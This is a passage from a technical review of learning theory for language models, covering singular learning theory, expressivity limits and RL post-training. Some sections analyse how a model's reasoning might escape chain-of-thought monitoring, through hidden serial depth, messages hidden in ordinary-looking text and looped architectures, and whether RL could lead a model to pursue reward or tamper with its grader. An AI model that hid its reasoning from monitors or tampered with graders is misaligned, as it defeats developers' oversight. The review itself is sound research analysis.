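The learner favours the solution with the lower F. A solution with a higher loss can have the lower F if its λ is low enough. For example, if its loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is lower by 10, the learner favours it as long as 0.01n < 10 log n, which holds up to about 9,100 samples. After that, the learner favours the solution with the lower loss, because n grows much faster than log n.

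At the scale of pretraining, the λ term is small for each sample. For Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens, log n is about 30. If we count each token as a sample, a λ advantage of 10 can make up for a loss difference of only 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Even an advantage of a billion makes up for only 0.002. So λ decides only between solutions of almost equal loss. (The theory assumes independent samples, which tokens in a text are not.)

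But solutions with almost equal loss can behave very differently, like the two models in the first section, whose average losses differed by only 0.000005. With 15.5 trillion tokens, a λ lower by about 2.6 million would outweigh that difference, and a model with a trillion weights could have a λ of up to half a trillion. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the one with the lower λ is favoured however much data there is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this because the behaviour developers intended may be more complex than a shortcut that nearly always agrees with it. Nobody has measured the difference in λ between two such solutions in a language model.

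### Measuring λ in language models

Researchers can't calculate λ for a large network, so they estimate it. They start from the trained weights, add noise while continuing to follow the gradient, and record how far the loss rises on average. Each constrained direction adds a fixed amount to the rise, and free directions add nothing. In small transformers, changes in the estimate coincide with stages of learning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training and have not yet predicted one.

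The largest models with published λ estimates appear to be those in Urdshals, Lau and colleagues' *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the researchers looked for an independent check on their estimates. In theory, a model with a lower λ should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights, because a larger region around them has nearly the same loss. They rounded the weights of Pythia models more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98), and both grew as training went on.

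This is good evidence that the estimate tracks some kind of complexity, but it is less clear whether that complexity is λ. The theory defines λ for vanishingly small increases in loss, and an increase of 0.5 is very large. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and are probably some way from the true values.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied all 154 published training checkpoints of Pythia-1B on matching nested brackets. The standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. With a restraint strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the restraint.

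They therefore confined the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and separated the effect of ordinary curvature from all other effects, which made up about 0.03% of the estimate there. The estimate also kept growing at finer scales, because the curvatures ran continuously from large to small, with no gap between constrained and free directions. So they were measuring something close to the "effective number of parameters" that David MacKay defined from curvature in 1992. That may be useful, but it doesn't show the flatter-than-quadratic shapes, such as x⁴, that distinguish singular learning theory from older theories. The result comes from one model and one artificial task.

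In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied a related method to a somewhat larger model, a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score answers for use in RL, and this one tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers. They sampled model weights around the trained ones to estimate how each of about 74,500 training pairs affected this bias, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88% to 74% where the better answer had it, so the overall score hardly changed. The same weightings also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. These experiments support the sampling method as a practical tool, but they don't test whether training favours a low λ.

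### Is gradient descent close to Bayesian learning?

The formula for F describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. Gradient descent instead follows one path from one starting point. A region of low loss could be enormous and still be unreachable by gradient descent. Supporters of singular learning theory acknowledge this gap and have several replies.

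Some of the evidence is experimental, including Mingard and colleagues' 2021 comparison, although it used small classifiers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite another experiment, on small transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. During training, these models first approached a general method with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorized solution with a higher one. A Bayesian learner would make the same switch as its data grew. In *Patterning*, a 2026 paper on small models, researchers changed the training data to target λ and so chose which of two algorithms a model would learn for checking parentheses. Their method assumes that SGD finds what a Bayesian learner would favour, so its success is some evidence for that assumption.

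Other replies are mathematical. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies how noise moves the weights once the loss has reached zero. One of his examples includes, as a special case, the loss x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, the loss rises as y² near the x-axis, so λ is 1/2 there, and as x⁴ near the y-axis, where λ is 1/4. His heuristic calculation for small learning rates indicates that noise carries weights from the x-axis to the origin, after which they remain on the y-axis, where λ is lower. For more general losses, he derives a candidate description of the motion that also tends toward lower λ.

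This would be a real reason for SGD to favour a low λ, but the result has strict conditions. The noise must be equally strong in every direction, which SGD's noise isn't. The loss must be a smooth (analytic) function, which rules out networks with ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights must already be at a minimum of the loss, whereas developers usually stop pretraining while the loss is still falling. Larsson also hasn't proved that the actual motion converges to the one he describes.

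Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a modified Bayesian distribution that accounts for how accessible each region is. If they are right, a region's volume affects where training ends but isn't enough to predict it.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2021 comparison, raised a different objection in a 2023 critique. He argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why networks generalize well, even if training is Bayesian. The theory measures complexity by a network's own weights, so it would still have to explain why functions that are simple in this sense are the right ones for real data. Urdshals and colleagues have since proved that a low λ allows a short description of the data, but the code they use gives short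 descriptions to whatever fills a large volume of the model's own weight space, so their proof leaves Skalse's question open.

### Measures of simplicity can disagree

Dragutinović and colleagues found that a network can learn a more complex clue before a simpler one. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each image, at a position that gave away the answer. A single pixel is surely a simpler clue than the shape of a digit. Yet with SGD the network relied mainly on the shape for much of training, while with Muon it began to use the pixel earlier. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD became the worse choice. Which clue the network used depended on the optimizer and on how strong each clue was in the data.

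Measures of simplicity also disagree about parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity has a very short description, but flipping any single bit changes the answer, so by sensitivity it is as complex as a function can be. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is the obvious candidate for a general measure, but no algorithm can calculate it in general, and it depends on the programming language. For a neural network, the architecture and the optimizer take the place of the programming language, and both are still changing.

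Anyone who claims that training will produce one goal rather than another because it is simpler has to say which measure of simplicity they mean. They also need evidence that training large models favours solutions that are simple by that measure. So far, researchers have applied these measures to bracket matching, word transformations and binary functions, but not to goals.

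## Do theories of what transformers can compute predict what language models do?

Expressivity theory is the study of what a transformer could compute if we were free to choose its weights. A standard test case is parity, the task from the last section of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. A typical result is a proof that some transformer of a given kind solves a task at every input length, or that none does. People concerned with AI safety care about such limits because a model that has them might need to write out its reasoning, where people can read it.

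### Majority and parity

An easier question about a string of bits is majority, which asks whether at least half of them are 1.

An attention head gives each position a weight and returns the weighted average of the values there. With equal weights, the average for the string 10110 is 0.6. Comparing this average with ½ solves majority at any length.

Theorists often simplify attention to "hard" attention, in which a head copies from the single highest-scoring position. Such a head can find a 0 anywhere in a string of bits, which is enough to check whether all bits are 1, but it can't take an average. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate hard-attention transformers, and proofs from the 1980s show that such circuits can't compute majority or parity unless they grow enormously with the input. Majority is therefore difficult for transformers in theories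 that use hard attention, but easy in those that use ordinary "soft" attention.

Parity is difficult even for soft attention. With 100 bits, the network has to distinguish an average of 0.50 from 0.51, and the correct answer changes 100 times as the number of 1s rises from 0 to 100, compared with once for majority. Parity is still possible in principle, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) cites an explicit construction from 2022 that needs only two soft-attention layers.

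### Seven theories, one set of tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven theories predict for the same 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had gaps, and then tested the predictions.

Three of the theories do not include averaging. The star-free languages are exactly those that hard attention can recognize when each position attends only to earlier ones and has no other information about its place. AC⁰ is the class of AND/OR/NOT circuits just described. BAPO splits the input in two and passes only a short summary and a few selected tokens from the first part to the second.

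TC⁰ and MPC allow more computation. TC⁰ adds gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on, and circuits with these gates can simulate soft attention. MPC treats positions as machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, with unlimited computation between rounds. Both give an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

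C-RASP, a programming language, instead gives a lower bound on what transformers can compute, because every C-RASP program compiles into a working transformer. In C-RASP, information moves between positions only by counting, for example how many earlier brackets were open.

Sensitivity is the only one of the seven that concerns training. It is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, this is every bit, while for majority on 100 bits it averages only about 8. Work from 2024 showed that high sensitivity makes good solutions sharp and isolated in weight space. The theory therefore predicts that training will miss them, and a simplicity bias would have a similar effect.

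Besides majority and parity, the tasks include looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. In "induction" tasks, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and move to the symbol that followed it, doing this one, two or three times.

Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

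- They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on each task, at input sizes from 8 to 256 and with up to 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs came 90% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy at size 256.
- They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and method of encoding positions. One run that succeeded at every length was enough.
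- They gave five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off. A task counted as easy if any one model met the 90% standard at size 128.

The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The last row is a rule that ignores the task and always answers "hard".

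| | Tasks classed as hard (of 19) | Small transformers (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 11 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 19 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

### Beaten by a rule that ignores the task

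The language models solved only two of the 17 tasks: checking whether all (or any) bits are 1, and checking whether a graph's list of edges contains a given edge. Predicting "hard" for every task would therefore be right on 15, three more than the best theory. Theories that class more tasks as hard also rank higher in the last column, so the scores there mostly measure how often a theory predicts "hard".

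C-RASP does help predict what small transformers can learn. It predicts five more tasks correctly than the rule does, and three more on longer inputs. Averaging also helps, since small transformers learned majority and still solved it on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training, which contradicts the three theories without averaging.

But success on small transformers didn't carry over to language models. The two had matching results on only 11 of the 17 shared tasks, so even a perfect theory of the small transformers would have predicted the language models' results less accurately than always guessing "hard". The small transformers learned majority, lookup by position and one-step induction, but the language models failed all three at size 128. On the edge-list task, the language models succeeded and the small transformers failed.

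The comparison is imperfect because the small networks were trained on each task, while the language models were given three examples. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization, training data and learning many tasks at once also matter. None of the seven theories includes these factors. The five language models are not among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may solve more tasks without reasoning.

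### Right answers for wrong reasons

Across all seven theories, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions about language models were right, compared with 11 of 69 "easy" ones. Much of this gap arose because 88% of the tasks turned out to be hard for the language models. For small transformers, where outcomes were more balanced, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions and 47 of 83 "easy" ones were right.

In these theories, a task counts as easy if suitable weights exist, or even if nobody has ruled them out, but a trained model has to find those weights. If no suitable weights exist, training must fail. It can also fail for many other reasons, so a prediction that a task is hard will seem confirmed whatever caused the failure.

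A theory can correctly predict a failure but be wrong about its cause, and parity seems to be an example. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all class parity as hard because their idealized transformers can't express it. But real transformers trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings scored only 49.7% to 59.1% on those same examples, little or no better than guessing. Only 256 such strings exist, so each appeared in training hundreds of times, and the transformers still didn't memorize the answers. That looks like a failure of training, which is what Sensitivity predicts.

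C-RASP's correct predictions about two- and three-step induction have a similar flaw. It classes induction as hard because its programs can't look something up by content, but real attention heads can. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a lookup among 2^m items, one soft-attention head of width m + 2 is enough, whereas a C-RASP program needs on the order of 2^m/m counting operations. For a million items (m = 20), the head needs a width of 22 and the program needs roughly 50,000 operations. Small transformers did learn one-step induction, so their failure on longer chains needs another explanation.

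The edge-list task gives the clearest evidence that training was the obstacle. Small transformers failed it when they were trained on only the final answer. When the researchers put the query first and labelled every edge as a match or not, the same kind of network learned the task at nearly every size.

Even a correct theorem about expressivity may not apply at the lengths people test, because such theorems limit what a transformer of fixed depth can do on inputs of unlimited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that if depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, transformers can track a changing state and determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected. To combine 128 successive updates, for instance, a network can merge neighbouring pairs into 64, then 32, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. Language models have dozens of layers, so their failures on 128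 updates don't show that they hit a formal limit.

Some of the limits, including every "hard" prediction from TC⁰ and MPC, also rest on unproved conjectures, which can turn out to be false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. The seven theories don't use that hypothesis, but the announcements are a reason not to treat a conditional limit as proven.

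### What intermediate tokens change

All these predictions are about a single forward pass, with no written reasoning before the answer. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token it produces becomes input for the next pass, so the number of steps is no longer limited by the number of layers. For parity, the model can go through the string bit by bit, writing 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. On 1011 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step needs only the previous token and one new bit, however long the string is.

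How much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it generates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can recognize every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. For example, it can track five objects as they swap places, which theorists conjecture a transformer cannot do in a single pass on long inputs.

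*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, with polynomially many tokens, a transformer can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that even with low numerical precision, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) using a number of tokens roughly proportional to t plus the input length.

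These results, too, describe what suitable weights could do, and don't guarantee that training finds them. But they correctly predict the direction of the effect for GPT-5. When Altabaa and colleagues turned on reasoning at medium effort, the model solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity and graph paths. The exceptions were nested brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. The researchers attribute the bracket failures mainly to the demanding answer format, which required every legal next symbol after each prefix. Some addition answers ran out of tokens, but excluding them wouldn't have changed any grade.

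Reasoning also fixed GPT-5's failures on majority and simple lookup, which a transformer can do in a single pass and which small transformers learned to do. So GPT-5 currently needs to write out some computations even though no known limit requires it. Better training could remove that need without changing the architecture, and expressivity theory doesn't support a safety argument that relies on that need.

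### Does long reasoning have to be visible?

Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of bad intentions. One argument for doing so is that a transformer can't carry out a long series of dependent steps internally, because information passes from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens it writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest series of dependent elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, between two points that people can read. Adding 1,024 numbers contributes only ten operations to this series, because the additions can run in parallel pairs.

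At the maximum context length, the chain has at most 4,490 operations for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27B version. Context length barely affects this bound, since doubling it adds only eight operations for the 1B model. But if the 1B model passed its hidden state back to itself for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, the bound would be about 4.5 million.

A computation that needs a longer chain of dependent operations than the model can perform between tokens must pass through the tokens, but it is hard to know which computations need such a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in a general mathematical setting as a task that probably can't be done with low depth, but that result also depends on conjectures and concerns growing problem sizes. Nobody has shown that a particular plan to deceive a developer needs more than 4,490 dependent operations, or more than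 11,662.

Passing through tokens also doesn't make reasoning readable, since a transformer could in principle hide a message in ordinary-looking text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a refined measure that developers can calculate before training. By design, it counts tokens as readable if the model learned them from human text in pretraining, even if later RL makes the chain of thought illegible. A low score therefore does not rule out illegible reasoning.

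The score also depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds. Its hidden depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate versions, and many times larger if they can't.

No open-weight model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000 by the refined measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. A change of architecture could increase depth quickly. For example, a looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops.

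Press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, although the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says OpenAI is reportedly limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. It also relays the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer one.

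That comparison holds only if hidden computation starts over with each token. In some looped designs, the early layers can use what deeper passes computed for previous tokens. Hidden reasoning could then build up across an answer even with few loops per token. A per-token depth limit would no longer force the model to write its reasoning down.

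## What does theory say about reinforcement learning on language models?

Most of the theory covered so far assumes fixed data with a correct answer for every token, whereas in RL a model learns from its own outputs and usually gets only one score per output. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note that a conversation can easily exceed 10,000 tokens, while famous earlier RL systems for games such as Go took between 250 and 3,000 actions.

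Theorists have one exact result about RL. It describes the best possible outcome of training but is much less informative about what training actually reaches.

### The ideal solution

A policy π gives each complete output y a probability π(y). Many RL methods reward high scores but penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before RL. They maximize

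J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from π. Because r(y) equals β·log e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β·E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

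π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and therefore J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π\*.

Ideal RL therefore only reweights what the model could already do. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and an output with probability zero stays at zero. But the reweighting can be drastic. Suppose a behaviour has a base probability of 0.001 and receives a reward of 1, while everything else receives 0. At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. At β = 0.2, the factor is only e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to 13%. Making the behaviour certain incurs a penalty of β·ln 1000, which the reward exceeds at β = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.69, but not at β = 0.2, where it is 1.38.

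In practice, the penalty may not hold a model near its starting point. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, train without it, as developers do in published reports on large training runs. Other developers keep the penalty but periodically reset its reference to the latest version of the model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that the exponents from successive rounds then add up. Ten ideal rounds at β = 1 have the same result as one at β = 0.1, so the rare behaviour again ends at 96%.

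### What training can find

Real training can reinforce only what the model samples. In 64 samples, a behaviour with probability 0.001 appears at least once only about 6% of the time. If it doesn't appear, every output gets the same score, so the batch provides no signal for favouring one output over another.

The basic method, REINFORCE, follows the gradient of the average reward:

∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y)·∇π(y) = E[r(y)·∇log π(y)].

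The basic policy gradient method samples outputs, multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its reward, and adds up the results. Since an output's log-probability, log π(y), is a sum over its tokens, the same reward multiplies every token's gradient, including the gradients of any mistaken tokens.

GRPO, a popular descendant of REINFORCE, compares several outputs for the same prompt. It weights each output by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one output in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, all the weights are zero.

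Rare behaviours are slow to learn even without sampling noise. If a model chooses between two outputs, and p is the probability of the rewarded one, exact gradient steps on the raw scores give dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)². The time to reach 50% is then roughly proportional to 1/p₀ when the starting probability p₀ is small.

| Base probability | Ideal solution, β = 0.1 | Ideal solution, β = 0.2 | Appears in 64 samples | Relative time to reach 50% with exact gradients and no penalty |
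|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 94% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 60% | 47% | 8 |
| 0.001 | 96% | 13% | 6% | 76 |

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by using RL to train models to produce one exact film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.52% of the time before RL and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to only 10%, and Qwen3-8B, which never produced it in 10,000 samples before RL, didn't learn it. These models differ in other ways too, but the researchers also used supervised training to raise Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate to 14%, and RL then raised it to 98.7%.

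The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B did reach nearly 50% when the reward gave partial credit for how close an output was to the quotation. On a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time, all-or-nothing rewards raised the rate to 10%, while credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. The researchers could design such good partial credit because they already knew the solution to that one problem. Still, RL can teach a model to do something it almost never does if each step is rewarded.

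### Does reward become the model's goal?

A common argument in AI safety is that because RL maximizes reward, a sufficiently capable model will come to want reward and might seize control of its grader to get more. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged this in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*.

Turner's argument starts from the update r(y)·∇log π(y), where the reward r(y) only scales a change to the weights. The network doesn't normally receive the reward as an input, and the update strengthens whatever internal computation produced the output. If two models write the same correct code, one by imitating careful programmers and the other to satisfy the grader, a high reward strengthens the imitation in the first model and the motive to satisfy the grader in the second.

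Two mathematical facts support this reading. First, adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and so Σ∇π(y) = 0. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore give the same average update as rewards of 0 and −1, which means the reward does not work like a payment. Second, supervised training uses the same gradient formula, with r = 1 for every example answer, and few people conclude that a model trained this way wants to match its training set.

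Training a model on reward therefore doesn't imply that reward becomes its goal. The equation also shows that a model which never tampers with its grader during training gets no direct reinforcement for tampering. It could still become more likely to tamper, because reinforcing its other behaviours changes the same weights. Where fine-tuning is nearly linear, the neural tangent kernel describes such side effects, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) extends that analysis to RL.

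The equation doesn't determine which goal, if any, a model acquires instead. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had one feature and negative text when it didn't. A second feature always appeared together with the first, so relying on either one earned the same reward. The model tended to rely on whichever feature was easier to detect after pretraining.

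Critics of Turner's argument can accept the equation and still expect some models to pursue reward. Graders are imperfect, and when one rewards something other than what the developers intended, a model that aims for a high score will get more reward than one that aims for the intended behavior. Training on many flawed graders would then reinforce aiming for the score, provided that aim appears in the samples. It seems more likely to appear with language models than with the game-playing agents of earlier RL, because language models learn about graders and reward during pretraining and don't have to discover them by trial and error.

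Another objection is that Turner's argument doesn't apply to agents that predict the reward of each option and pick the highest, because reward is the target of their search. A language model could learn to plan this way internally, though the policy gradient doesn't require it to.

The ideal solution, π\*, can't show whether RL makes models want reward, so appealing to it is a weaker reply. Only reward and base probability matter in that solution, which specifies outputs on the training prompts. Models with quite different motives could produce the same outputs there, so we need experiments on which goals models learn to settle the question.

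### Why RL favours the usual route

Gradient steps change the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers, which the ideal solution preserves. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Each exact gradient step changes an answer's raw score in proportion to π(y)·(r(y) − average reward). A and B earn the same reward, but A's score at first rises three times as fast because the model gives that answer three times as often. The ideal solution would keep A three times as common as B, but with gradient steps A is eight times as common when the model is right 90% of the time, and 24 times as common at 99%.

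Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a similar result for chains of reasoning. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one. Each state represents an assertion, and a path is hard if it includes at least one step the base model rarely takes. They prove that, without a KL penalty, REINFORCE, GRPO and two related methods eventually push the probability of every valid hard path arbitrarily close to zero. The model then fails on questions that only a hard path can solve.

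The proof assumes that pretraining has learned the chain perfectly, that the policy is a simple table of scores, and that training uses exact gradients. It also assumes that among valid paths, the ones the base model takes more often are correct on proportionally more questions. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, because it gives common paths a higher average reward from the start.

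Bu and colleagues tested their results only in simulations of a chain with four layers of two states each. REINFORCE raised the share of valid easy paths from 22% to 94% and cut the share of valid hard paths from 8% to 3%. On a second task that wasn't in training, valid paths of either kind fell from 21% to 2%. With a KL penalty, valid hard paths rose to 16% and results on the second task also improved, but 37% of paths on the first task were still invalid, compared with 2% for REINFORCE. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their results apply directly to large models.

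Huang and colleagues show that the best answer can become rarer while the average reward rises. For example, suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 15%, a decent one earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and the remaining probability is spread over many answers that earn 0. After one gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores, the decent answer rises to 53% and the best one falls to 14.6%, while the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.63. In their theorem, the base model needs at most six tries on average to give a best answer, yet REINFORCE can take exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. This happens with exact gradients and for any strength of penalty for moving away from the base model.

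In the theory, resetting the reference prevents the collapse because each round can then use a strong penalty and move the policy only a short way. The full guarantees cover policies that are linear in frozen features, which is again the lazy regime. The experiments use constructed examples instead of language models.

Tests on real models support part of this theory. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and compared 16 answers per question before and after RL, on 240 questions. The average number of distinct solution strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory would suggest. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That doesn't prove RL created these strategies, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing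 from 16 answers 44% of the time.

It is less clear whether RL makes models stop solving hard problems that they could sometimes solve before. Researchers measure this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N tries. If the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises one to 50% and reduces the other to zero, Pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, while Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues most often found this pattern of higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024, especially in mathematics.

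On BoxNet, a task at which the base model rarely succeeded, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in Pass@1024 on a coding benchmark. Cheng and colleagues' theory, in which RL shifts probability among existing strategies, allows Pass@1024 to rise or fall. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which to expect, but for that we would need to know which strategies each problem requires and how similarly the model processes the problems.

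### How far RL moves a model

Training on one task often damages a model's other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL does less damage than supervised training because many policies can solve the new task, and RL arrives at one close to the original.

According to one theorem, policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. The argument treats training as alternating between keeping only the successful samples and fitting the closest policy the network can represent. The theorem is an idealization even for a model with three possible answers. If two of them, A and B, are correct and A starts out three times as likely as B, an exact fit would preserve that ratio, but small gradient steps on the model's raw scores don't.

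The main idea still holds in that example, because RL stays much closer to the original policy than supervised training on an unusual correct answer does. At 99% accuracy, the gradient-trained policy has a KL divergence of 1.02 from the original, slightly above the minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy. Supervised training towards B alone, the unusual correct answer, would give 2.23.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea without a KL penalty on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct (using mathematics, science questions and tool use) and on a 7-billion-parameter robot model. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in a toy experiment with handwritten digits and 0.71 in the language models.

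They also tested whether RL itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. In the toy experiment, they worked out the correct labelling closest to the original model and used it for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with RL. In the science task, removing the negative weights on wrong answers made little difference, but replacing the model's own outputs with outputs from another source did. Staying close to the original model seems to matter more than the algorithm, and training on a model's own outputs is one way to stay close.

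The direction of this effect carried over from a toy experiment to a language model. But Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the effect holds at frontier scale, and RL doesn't always protect other abilities. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training moved the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks.

Researchers have also looked for this closeness in the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights appeared unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Training only the weights that had changed, with the rest frozen, reproduced nearly the same model.

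Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012. At Cheng and colleagues' learning rate of one millionth, Adam would have to push it in the same direction for about 60 steps before the stored value changed. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training at higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

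*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the pretrained weights determine where RL makes its visible changes, a pattern that rounding doesn't explain. The paper compared five RL versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on different data with different methods. In one layer examined closely, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Rotating the weights in a way that left the model's outputs the same removed this overlap. RL also tended to avoid the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly, whereas supervised training changed them.

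RL may still change behaviour substantially. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, much worse than KL divergence did. An edit to the weights can therefore matter much more or much less than its size would suggest.

### Forecasting the gains from more RL

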